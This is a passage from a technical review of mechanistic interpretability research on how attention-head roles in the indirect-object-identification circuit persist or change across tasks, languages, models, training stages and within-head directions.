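Each k pairs a direction u_k on the query side with a direction v_k on the key side, and σ_k scales the pair's contribution to the score. Since x_i is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score splits into one term for each combination of component and direction. Franco and colleagues call each term a candidate *signal*. They estimate how much each candidate raises the attention weight, then remove candidates, largest first, until the weight drops below a threshold. They treat the removed candidates as the causes of the attention, then repeat the process for each head that wrote one of them.

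The final attention weight is the quantity that matters, because the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the scores of the other tokens. If a mover gives "Kelly" a score of 3 and "Jack" a score of 0, and there are no other tokens, "Kelly" gets 95 per cent of the attention. Removing a signal that added 2.5 to the score of "Kelly" alone reduces this to 62 per cent. Removing a signal that added 2.5 to both scores leaves it at 95 per cent.

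Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI prompts from 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order, and grouped the circuits for the prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name comes first. The split is sharper when the comparison includes signals as well as components. Head 9.9, a mover, has that role in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention are very different.

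In some prompts, the repeated name comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues interpret as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the inhibitors, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then forms a query at "to" that matches the key at "Kelly", attends there and moves the name to the output. The signal isn't specific to names, since the texts that activate it most strongly include computer code in which a variable ending in 2 follows one ending in 1.

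The prompt representing the other group is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer, "Justin", comes first, so a signal for a second item could not identify it. The traced signals have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token" and tokens in parallel structures that mirror something earlier. Both traces also contain a signal for proper nouns. Five MLP blocks and head 0.8 write this signal at "Justin", and a matching signal appears at "to". The match makes movers 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to the name.

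Franco and colleagues compared the traces by adding up the signals entering each head and measuring the cosine similarity of the totals, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity is negative for the query side of head 9.9, so the inputs are partly opposed, and close to zero for the key side.

Franco and colleagues conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to identify the answer in the two kinds of sentence. The opposed queries also fit a simpler explanation, in which part of the difference is a single variable taking two values. The inhibitors mainly transmit the position of the repeated name, and a signal that distinguishes "the repeated name came first" from "the repeated name came second" would naturally point in opposite directions in the two groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because the keys show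 no such reversal and some of the earlier heads also differ.

Head 9.9 remains a mover in either case. A list of heads would not show the difference, because 9.9 is on the list for both kinds of sentence. A chain of roles can show it more easily, because it describes what a mover receives separately from what it does, but the chain must include what the detectors and inhibitors transmit. The trace for "Kelly" also casts some doubt on the name "inhibitor". Franco and colleagues say that head 8.6 suppresses "Jack", but the signal they describe works by matching "Kelly", so in this sentence the head seems to point to the right name at least as much as it rules out the wrong one.

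These traces have several weaknesses. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the threshold by a rule of thumb and that the method does not trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. They also call their interpretations suggestive, because language models wrote them. In the automated version, one language model described each signal from the texts that activated it most, and another judged whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. For the two traces above, they used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, but did not run the full test. The detailed comparison uses only one representative prompt from each group. ACC++ also explains where a head attends but does not retest what it copies.

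### Changes of wording and language

The order of the names matters less in Pythia-160M. Its circuits form many small groups that mostly correspond to the wording of the sentence. For example, one prompt describes people "working at the store" and another describes them "commuting to the station". The second prompt contains "to" twice, before "the station" and at the end. Head 4.5 helps detect the repeated name in both prompts. In the second, it also responds to the repeated "to", which helps the model treat the final "to" as introducing the recipient. The head seems to detect repetition in both cases, so its role stays the same, though the wording changes how often the head performs it.

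Gemma-2 2B's circuits tend to separate by the order of the names, but many groups mix name orders and wordings, so the model fits neither pattern. Even for two wordings with overlapping groups, some heads in both representative circuits, such as 1.4 and 8.1, receive almost unrelated signals in the two circuits.

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran 800 prompts through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for the four languages share many components. When the comparison includes signals, the circuits group first by the order of the names and then by language, so some signals work in all four languages and others are specific to one. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mix the most. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlates with standard measures of grammatical distance (0.83) and family distance (0.88),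 and Gemma-2 2B gives similar figures. Franco and colleagues warn that this is a small number of pairs. Each language also appears in three of them, so one unusual language could have a large effect on the correlation.

Changing how the prompt states a task may affect a component's role less than changing the task itself. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples with prompts that give instructions. On average, 73 per cent of the heads it associates with a task appear for both kinds of prompt, and these heads produce the same outputs in each. When another task reuses a head, the head often produces different outputs. But a head can keep the same role and still produce different outputs because its inputs have changed.

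### When both names occur twice

The IOI circuit is usually summarized as discarding the repeated name. If that is all it does, it should fail when both names appear twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name appears more often than John's. Wang and colleagues had tried similar sentences on the whole model. Nainani and colleagues also tested the 26-head circuit alone by ablating everything outside it.

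| Prompt | Whole model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model gets worse as mentions of Mary accumulate, but it still ranks "Mary" above the other name on about 89 per cent of DoubleIO prompts. The circuit hardly gets worse. Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's result to the way researchers test circuits, rather than to the circuit being more capable than its discoverers thought.

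In the original sentences only "John" occurs twice, so the circuit keeps routes into the detectors from the second "John" and ablates the corresponding routes from all other tokens. On DoubleIO the circuit can therefore detect that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, so the choice of edges in effect gives it the answer. Nainani and colleagues call this *S2 hacking*, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject. The effect is clear in head 8.6, which attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. The whole model does not work this way, so the circuit's high score on DoubleIO is an artefact of the ablation.

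To find out what the whole model does, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences. The same heads had the largest effects at each step, and no new movers appeared. Restoring ten edges that carry information about the second "Mary" to the detectors brought the circuit's logit difference down to 1.62, or 77 per cent of the model's. The TripleIO circuit needed another ten edges for the third "Mary". The circuits for the new sentences share 92 and 85 per cent of their edges with the original one. These figures are high partly because the researchers kept the whole original circuit and only added edges to it.

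The heads appear to keep their roles when both names occur twice. The detectors mark two repeats instead of one, and the inhibitors receive conflicting information, which reduces the model's preference for "Mary". The heads' roles and connections explain this reduction, but the one-line summary does not, because it treats a matter of degree as a rule that the model discards every repeated name. The roles do not explain why the model still usually prefers "Mary". Inhibitors 7.3 and 7.9 contribute by attending mostly to the second "John", even in the whole model, but why they do so is uncertain.

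Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2, a previous token head, helps determine which name the model chooses. It responds much more strongly to whichever name came first, so "previous token head" is too broad a description here. But their proposal is hard to reconcile with the model doing better when "Mary" comes first. By the standard account of the circuit, a stronger response to "Mary" should help mark that name as a repeat and turn the movers away from it, which would make the model do worse. They leave a fuller study of this choice to later work.

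### Heads that oppose the right answer

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) makes the clearest claim that heads change roles between tasks. The study concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. A function vector is built from the outputs of certain heads and can make the model perform the task when researchers insert it into another prompt. Wang looked for such heads that are sensitive to the labels in the examples, and asked whether each one helps or hinders the right answer.

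In the main tasks, each prompt shows four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, each labeled A or B, and then a fifth pair that the model must label. In the "hierarchical" family, the hidden rule might be that the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. In the "modular" family, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Testing both families on three Pythia models (410M, 1B and 1.4B) gives six settings.

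Wang assigned roles with pairs of prompts that have the same final question but different rules in their examples. Changing the rule shifts the model's preference between the labels by some amount s. An intervention on one head's direct route to the output reproduces a part e of that shift. The head's score is the average of e/s:

- a *writer* scores at least 0.05, so it moves the model towards the right label;
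- a *canceller* scores at most −0.05, so it moves the model away from it.

If the rule change shifts the preference by 2.0 and the head contributes −0.4, the ratio is −0.2. Head 11.4 in Pythia-410M averaged a ratio of −0.22 on the hierarchical task and −0.19 on the modular one, which makes it a canceller on both. The six settings produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted once for each family.

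Wang then removed whole groups of heads on 500 new prompts per setting. Removing the cancellers raised the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.13 to 0.29, which multiplies its odds by about 1.14 to 1.34. Accuracy rose in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the writers lowered the relative log-probability by 0.25 to 0.99. On the hierarchical task in Pythia-410M, removing the writers changed it by −0.25 and removing the cancellers by +0.29, but removing both groups together changed almost nothing, so testing only the combined group would have made these heads seem unimportant.

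However, the models did poorly on these tasks, with accuracy between 54.6 and 60.8 per cent before any intervention. If the prompts sampled rules and numbers evenly, always giving the label for "rule not met" would score about 61 per cent on the hierarchical task and 71 per cent on the modular one. So the cancellers may be opposing something other than a successful inference of the rule. The effects on accuracy also depend on the kind of ablation. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy on the modular task rose, although the writers are supposed to support the right answer.

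Wang tested whether the groups from Pythia-410M keep their roles on other tasks. The groups kept their opposing effects when the rule family changed. When prompts asked for a country's capital, both canceller groups still worked against the right answer, with effects of 0.14 and 0.23 on its logit. On antonym prompts, however, removing the six hierarchical cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the group had been strongly supporting that answer.

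Head 11.4 is the main example of a reversal in a single head, but the change is small. Removing it lowered the logit of the right antonym by 0.069 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.028 to 0.109), while its effect on capitals was close to zero. Other heads seem to cause most of the group's reversal, judging by Wang's lists of heads. The three modular cancellers (11.4, 12.0 and 14.3) all belong to the hierarchical group too, and removing only those three had no clear effect on antonyms. The drop of 1.56 must therefore depend largely on the remaining three heads (10.8, 13.1 and 19.15), separately or in combination with the others.

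A reversal like this also need not be a change of role. "Writer" and "canceller" describe whether a head helps the right answer, which can change when the answer does, even if the head does the same thing. The negative movers in GPT-2 small work against the answer because they lower the logit of "Mary". Merullo and colleagues found that the negative mover in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which made it the most important head for getting the answer right. The heads in both models lower the logit of what they attend to, but by Wang's definitions those in GPT-2 small would be cancellers and the one in GPT-2 Medium would be a writer.

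Head 11.4 might be a similar case. Almost all of its negative contribution on the rule tasks comes from the positions of the labels in the examples. If it lowers the logits of words at those positions, it could count against a right answer that has already appeared as a label, as A and B usually have, but not against an antonym that hasn't. Wang does not test this explanation, and it would not by itself account for the lack of an effect on capitals, which are also new words. Wang also uses different measures, comparing the right label with the wrong one on the rule tasks but taking only the logit of the right word on antonyms and capitals. Wang acknowledges that the task and the measure changed together.

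### Different effects on later heads

A role also includes which later part uses a component's output, and this could change even if the component itself behaves as before. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this by giving models the same facts with different instructions. Each prompt states whether A links to B, B to C and A to C. One instruction asks whether a path runs from A through B to C, and another asks whether A links directly to C. They nudged the output of one head and measured how later heads responded. In all five models tested, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the instruction changed the pattern of responses. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, for example, one head's effect on a later one more than doubled.

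In another experiment on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the written instruction stayed the same, but a vector added to the model's internal state at an early layer switched it from reporting the link from A to B to reporting the link from B to C. The same later heads then responded more to the newly relevant link. These heads seem to keep their role, carrying whichever fact the task calls for, while their input changes.

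Adding the vector also changed how one head affected another. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear rules that predict a later head's response from a change in an earlier head, one with the added vector and one without it. Using the rule for the matching condition instead of the average of the two reduced the prediction error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma but only 5.0 per cent in Qwen. In Gemma at least, knowing the two heads and the connection between them isn't enough to predict what the connection does.

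A component's measured effect can change while its role stays the same, because attention weights are not linear in attention scores. An inhibitor that lowers a mover's score for "John" by 3 cuts the weight on "John" from 50 to about 5 per cent if the two names start with equal scores, but only from 0.7 to 0.03 per cent if "John" already trails by 5. In both cases the inhibitor lowers the score by the same amount, and the mover converts scores to weights by the same rule.

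To show that a head's role changes between tasks, researchers would have to measure the head the same way on both and find that its operation differs. For head 11.4, they could check whether attending to a word lowers that word's logit on the rule tasks and raises it on antonyms. If so, roles would describe the head poorly, because "mover" or "canceller" would be true of it only on certain tasks, and the description would need a new entry for each task on which the head did something else.

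## Do the same roles appear in other models and at other stages of training?

The label "head 9.9" in GPT-2 small doesn't identify the corresponding head in another model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two copies of a model trained from different random starting values could have the same mover under different numbers. Anyone who claims that another model contains the same mover therefore has to say what the two heads have in common.

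### Five kinds of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes on which parts of two models can correspond. The claims in the last column are invented examples.

| Axis | What the two parts share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what they do | both models have heads that copy names |
| Positional | where they are | in both, the heads are three quarters of the way through the layers |
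| Developmental | when they form | in both, the heads appear after about 4 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | how they interact with other parts | in both, earlier heads that attend to the repeated name steer them |
| Configurational | the geometry of their weights or activity | in both, their weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Function is the least demanding axis, since two heads that copy names match on it even if their layers, connections and weights differ. Trott argues that it is also the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing, and compares this with evolution, where different systems often achieve the same result in different ways. A match on the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike, and a mismatch can also be informative.

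A role in the IOI circuit includes a component's function, in Trott's sense, and also the later part that uses its output. The second belongs to the relational axis. Two models could therefore have the same functions but connect them differently. For example, both could have heads that copy names and heads that attend to the repeated name, but the attending heads might steer the copying heads in only one model.

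Trott tested two of the axes on previous token heads, in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly every run, strong attention to the previous token developed around 2 billion tokens into training, slightly earlier in the larger models. The growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes, though any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time would correlate strongly. The heads' position was less consistent, since in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott measured only attention, and notes that this is not enough to establish what the heads do.

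Whether two heads seem to share a function also depends on how broad the test is. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, head 3.2 gave 0.76 of its attention at the ambiguous word to the word that settles the meaning, which always came directly before it in these sentences. When Rivière and Trott moved that earlier word further away or used a different part of speech, the heads in Pythia-14M were fairly brittle, while several in Pythia-410M still attended to it. If the test had included only the original sentences, heads in the two models might have seemed to have the same function.

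### Heads that change while the chain stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed evidence that a chain of roles can persist when the components filling them change, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using versions saved at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens. They scored the heads in each circuit using Wang and colleagues' copying score for movers, McDougall and colleagues' test for copy suppression, and the usual attention pattern for induction heads. They scored successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", by how often the weights favour the right successor.

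In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. These heads did not appear much sooner in larger models.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 started to behave as a mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0 showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks remained steady. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they did not test this idea.

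To find out whether the algorithm for IOI also remained the same, they classified the heads afresh at each saved version and used path patching to calculate three ratios:

1. the direct effect of movers and copy suppression heads on the logits, divided by the direct effect of all heads;
2. the effect of inhibitors on the movers, divided by the effect of all earlier heads on the movers;
3. the effect of induction and duplicate token heads on the inhibitors, divided by the effect of all earlier heads on the inhibitors.

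"The algorithm is stable" means that these three ratios stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed, in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the first. Since they measure effects along particular connections, their stability is evidence on the relational axis as well as the functional one.

But the first ratio could hide a change, because it combines two roles. Suppose the movers' direct effect is 2.0, that of the copy suppression heads is 1.0, and all other heads together have 0.5. The ratio is 3.0/3.5, or 86 per cent. If the movers' effect later falls to 0.5 and that of the copy suppression heads rises to 2.5, the ratio is still 86 per cent, although the model now finds the answer mainly by suppressing "John" instead of copying "Mary". The third ratio uses a loose criterion for including heads,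 since a head needs only an above-average score for induction or for attending to duplicates, followed by a manual check. The ratios show that heads of the expected kinds continue to account for most of the effect, but not that each role's share stays the same.

The chain in Pythia also differs from the one in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression heads work against the answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of "John". They perform the same operation in both models, but in Pythia both names are already strongly predicted when these heads run, and the heads act on the name that occurs more often. The inhibitors steer only the movers, not the copy suppression heads. Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while larger Pythia models do, so its circuit must rely on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Whether the models share a role thus depends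 on how finely one defines it, since all of them have a detector but not all have a duplicate token head.

Larger models also had larger circuits. For IOI, the correlation between model size and the number of components was 0.72. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as more heads taking on the same role, rather than heads becoming more specialised. They caution that they studied simple tasks in a single family of models. All Pythia models share an architecture and training data, which may account for much of the agreement between them.

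### Four broader roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B, a larger model from another family, as it learned facts such as the capital of Canada. They studied 40 snapshots from between 20 and 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion. For each of 160 facts, they traced back from every predicted token to find which of the model's 1,024 heads contributed to it.

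The four roles describe where a head is active. A *general* head is active, on average, on more than 10 per cent of all tokens in the sentences. An *entity* head passes the same threshold on the subject and the answer, a *relation-answer* head passes it on the answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals, and a *fact-answer* head passes it on the answer to one particular fact. A head that qualifies for several roles gets the broadest one.

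General heads settled first and, of the four groups, most closely resembled their counterparts in the final model throughout training. The more specialised heads emerged later, and fact-answer heads changed most. At the last snapshot before the final model, the overlap between that snapshot's fact-answer heads and the final model's was only 0.2 (heads in both sets divided by heads in either). Heads in the early layers (0 to 10) and late layers (18 to 31) switched roles most often, and those in layers 10 to 18 least. Heads commonly switched from inactive to a fact-answer role or the reverse. Over the 40 snapshots, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423.

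This turnover is less dramatic than it sounds. The last snapshot comes less than a third of the way through training, so the overlap of 0.2 reflects change over almost 1.9 trillion further tokens. A small change in what a head contributes can also move it into or out of the narrowest role. For a relation with 20 facts and one-token answers, a head that contributes to one or two answers is a fact-answer head, and a head that contributes to three is a relation-answer head, provided it doesn't qualify for a broader role.

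More importantly, the labels describe the range of inputs on which a head is active, not the operation it performs. A mover, an inhibitor and a detector could all be general heads, and a head could switch from "fact-answer" to "relation-answer" by performing the same operation on more facts. The study shows that heads become active on different ranges of inputs during training. It does not contradict the finding in Pythia that a chain of operations can persist while its heads change, because it did not measure operations or the connections between heads. Hakimi and colleagues could not run the same analysis on Pythia because their tracing method does not work with Pythia's architecture.

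### IOI in three models of about a billion parameters

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports much less agreement between models. Xu looks for the IOI roles in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a few of its many MLP sub-networks for each token. All three models give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on at least 99.6 per cent of the prompts.

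Xu selected four groups of heads by their attention patterns. Previous token heads and induction heads had to show their usual patterns. Candidate movers had to attend from the last token to "Mary" more than to "John", and candidate inhibitors had to attend more to "John". Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their averages and measured the change in how often "Mary" was the top prediction.

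| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| previous token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| candidate movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| candidate inhibitors | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu compared the last two groups with random heads from the same layers. The candidate movers clearly mattered only in OLMoE, since ablating random heads in OLMo 1B caused an average drop of about 10 points, with wide variation. The candidate inhibitors mattered in both of the other models. In OLMoE, ablating them left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The induction heads had almost no effect in any model. Xu did not search for duplicate token heads or negative movers.

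Xu concludes that the three models solve the same task by different mechanisms, and that it makes no sense to ask for "the" circuit behind an ability across models of this size. The method is too weak to support this, because Xu identified roles by attention alone, without measuring what the heads copy or using path patching to see which later heads they affect. Some candidate inhibitors in Pythia may therefore be copy suppression heads like those Tigges and colleagues found there, which lower the logit of "John" directly.

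Another problem is self-repair. In GPT-2 small, backups compensate when the movers are ablated, so a test like Xu's could easily have missed even those movers. Something similar may have happened in Pythia 1B. Ablating the candidate movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the candidate inhibitors alone lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered it by 53 points and reversed the logit difference, from 4.00 to −0.47. The candidate movers evidently support the answer in some conditions, even though ablating them alone does not lower accuracy.

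Xu's results on another task show that selecting heads by their attention can be very misleading. The model had to recall which of two people lives in which city, and Xu picked the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most to the right city. Ablating them raised accuracy by 37 points. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI, with the right name ahead of the wrong one on only 57 per cent of prompts. But Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent on very similar sentences. The gap is so large that the prompts or the scoring probably differed in some way that Xu does not mention.

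For Pythia, the path patching by Tigges and colleagues is the better evidence. It covers a range of model sizes, including 1 billion parameters, and it measures direct effects, which compensation by later heads does not mask. There is no comparable evidence here for the OLMo models, so we don't know whether they use the chain.

Ablating previous token heads nearly destroyed performance on IOI in Pythia 1B and improved it in the other two models. General damage does not explain the loss, because the same ablation had no effect on Pythia's accuracy at completing a range of years. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads use the output of previous token heads, but ablating the induction heads in Pythia 1B lowered performance by just 1 point. Either other heads took over from the induction heads, or the previous token heads help through a route that the chain from GPT-2 small does not include.

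### Two heads are enough

A model trained only on IOI does not need the chain. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the task to sequences such as "John Mary John" between two marker tokens, with "Mary" as the answer. The models had no MLP blocks or normalisation. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about a half, while a one-layer model with two heads got every sequence right.

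Adhikari calls the two heads additive and contrastive. At the final marker, the additive head attends to the first two names and raises the logits of both. The contrastive head mostly raises the right name and lowers the wrong one. If C and W stand for the directions of the right and wrong names, the outputs add up to roughly

(C + W) + (C − W) = 2C

so the wrong name cancels out. The match is only approximate, because the contrastive head's output also has a component in the direction of C + W.

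The additive head can reasonably be called a mover, since it copies the names it attends to. The model has no inhibitor in the sense of the IOI circuit, because it has only one layer and so no later head whose attention an inhibitor could steer. The contrastive head is closer to a negative mover, which acts on the logits directly.

The model also has no separate detector. For any given pair of names, the equations for attention prevent the contrastive head from changing its relative attention to the first two names according to which one is repeated. The query at the final marker is always the same, and each key depends only on the name and position of its own token. If the head attends to "Mary" in second place twice as much as to "John" in first place, it does so whichever of them comes third. Adhikari describes the head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is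 not repeated, but this pattern is an average over all pairs. It can arise if some names attract more attention than others, because a strongly attracting name gets most of the attention when it appears once and splits it between two copies when it is repeated. So neither head finds the repeated name by comparing tokens, and the answer emerges only when the model adds up the heads' outputs.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, so that the later head can use the earlier one's output. At the third name, the earlier head attends more to the name that does not match, and so appears to store information about the answer at that position. The later head attends to that position from the final marker and reads the information. The earlier head does the work of both a detector and an inhibitor, comparing names and selecting one in a single step. When Adhikari removed the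 earlier head's output from only the later head's queries, accuracy fell by about 100 per cent. The fall was 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys. In the abstract, Adhikari describes the heads as interacting mainly through queries and keys, but these figures suggest queries and values.

These models are very small, and their data contains only six names and 60 possible sequences. Every training batch included all 60, so perfect accuracy does not show that the models learned a rule that would work for new names. They do show, however, that the task does not determine the roles. If the chain recurs in GPT-2 and Pythia, the cause must partly be something those models share, such as training on varied text. Adhikari suggests that circuits in pretrained models are more complicated because those models must do many tasks. Detecting repeated words and copying words from context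 help predict almost any text, so a pretrained model probably already has heads for both and can combine them for IOI. Training on IOI alone does not favor separate heads for the two jobs.

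## Do roles belong to whole attention heads or to smaller parts?

In Adhikari's two-layer model, a single head compares the names and selects one. GPT-2 small divides this work between detectors and inhibitors. Designers fix the number and size of the heads before training, and all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it. Training can therefore divide one job among several heads or fit several jobs into one, so a claim such as "head 9.9 is a mover" may assign the role to the wrong unit.

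*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) examines a small language model with four layers of six heads. Head 1.1 gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, so most rules would label it a previous token head. But at punctuation marks and line breaks it also seems to attend more to the token itself, so the label is an incomplete description of the head. Most of the other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token to some extent, so the function is not limited to head 1.1.

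### Directions inside a mover

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions inside the heads of GPT-2 small. They first combined each head's query and key matrices into one, and included the bias terms by adding a constant 1 to every token's vector. They then applied the singular value decomposition, the factorisation that Franco and colleagues used to trace signals into head 9.9. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the attention score is the same sum as in their work, with the added 1s:

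score(i, j) = Σ_k σ_k ([1, x_i] · u_k)([1, x_j] · v_k)

Each k labels a *singular direction*, with a strength σ_k, a query value (the first bracket) and a key value (the second). A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these directions because its queries and keys are 64 numbers long.

Here is an invented head with only two directions, attending from the final "to". The first direction has strength 2 and a query value of 1, and the second has strength 1 and a query value of 2. Each product in the table is strength × query value × key value.

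| Token | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 5 | 95% |
| first "John" | 2 × 1 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 2 | 5% |
| "gave" | 2 × 1 × (−1.5) = −3 | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 | −3 | under 0.1% |

Direction 1 separates names from verbs, and direction 2 separates the two names. Without direction 2, the head would attend to both names equally. If an earlier head changed the second query value from 2 to −2, the scores for "Mary" and "John" would become 1 and 4, and the head would attend to "John".

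To find out which directions matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues gave each one a mask value m between 0 and 1. They treated the output-value matrices and the MLP blocks in the same way, then trained the mask values while leaving the model's weights alone. Training minimised

L = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ m

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions, and the second penalises every direction the mask keeps. For output-value and MLP directions, a signal from an altered sentence replaces whatever the mask removes. For query-key directions, nothing replaces the removed part.

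On IOI, about 9 per cent of the directions kept a mask value above 0.01. The masked model gave the same answer as the full model on 77 per cent of sentences, and its accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the full model. Average mask values on the query-key side were highest in the movers, backups and negative movers that Wang and colleagues had listed, so the search through smaller parts identified much the same heads.

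Ahmad and colleagues then examined the scores that individual directions produce in the three movers.

| Head | Direction | What the direction favours |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 1 | the first token of the text |
| 9.6 | 7 | names (average score +3.52) over verbs such as "went" (−4.44) |
| 9.6 | 28 | names, especially at their first mention ("Kevin" scores 5.22, then 2.07) |
| 9.9 | 1 and 7 | the first token |
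| 9.9 | 16 | first mentions of a name over second mentions, by 2.31 on average |
| 9.9 | 51 | names, especially early ones |
| 10.0 | 1 and 5 | the first token |
| 10.0 | 3 | words other than "a", "the" and "and" |
| 10.0 | 6 and 7 | names and other nouns over verbs |
| 10.0 | 20 | the indirect object, in 54 to 59 per cent of cases |

They conclude that each head carries out several independent computations, but the evidence for some of the labels is weak. Direction 28 of head 9.6 supposedly picks out names, but it also gives "and" values between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the value for the second "Kevin". For direction 20 of head 10.0, they compare a result of 54 to 59 per cent with the model's success rate on the task, which they measured at 79 per cent. If the result comes from comparing the two names, guessing would give 50 per cent.

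It is also doubtful that these are separate functions. All the directions in the table belong to the query-key side, which only determines where a head attends. Their scores are added before a single softmax, so head 9.6 still has one attention pattern and copies whatever that pattern selects. A direction that favours names and another that favours first mentions both help determine which tokens the head copies. The first-token directions may give the head somewhere to attend when there is nothing to copy. On this view, the decomposition describes in more detail how the mover selects what to copy, rather than finding additional roles.

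Ahmad and colleagues compare direction 16 of head 9.9 to the inhibitors. The inhibitors write at the final "to", and the query side of this direction reads there, so their signal could enter the mover through it, though nobody has tested this. A lower score for second mentions doesn't explain how the mover also avoids the first "John".

The study has causal evidence only for another task, in which the model completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In this task, the relevant directions are on the output-value side. Each affects the logits in a fixed pattern, which the input can only scale or reverse. One direction in head 10.9, for example, raises the logits for "she" and "her". Ahmad and colleagues replaced the sizes of several such contributions with their averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions to "she" on masculine prompts,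 but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions to "he" on feminine prompts. Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100 and 67 per cent.

A direction in head 11.7 also points towards feminine words and has a much larger singular value, but its mask value is almost zero. It contributes nearly the same amount whether the prompt is about a man or a woman, so it can't help the model choose between "he" and "she". A label that seems plausible from the weights doesn't show that the model uses the direction for the task.

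The decomposition works on one head at a time, so it can't find a function that several heads share. It also requires the directions to be perpendicular, and there is no particular reason to expect a model's functions to be perpendicular. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as functional units.

### Splitting the parameters

Braun and colleagues avoid both restrictions by splitting each weight matrix across all the heads in a layer at once. Earlier methods mostly split a model's activations, the values it computes on a particular input. This one splits the weights that compute them:

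W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

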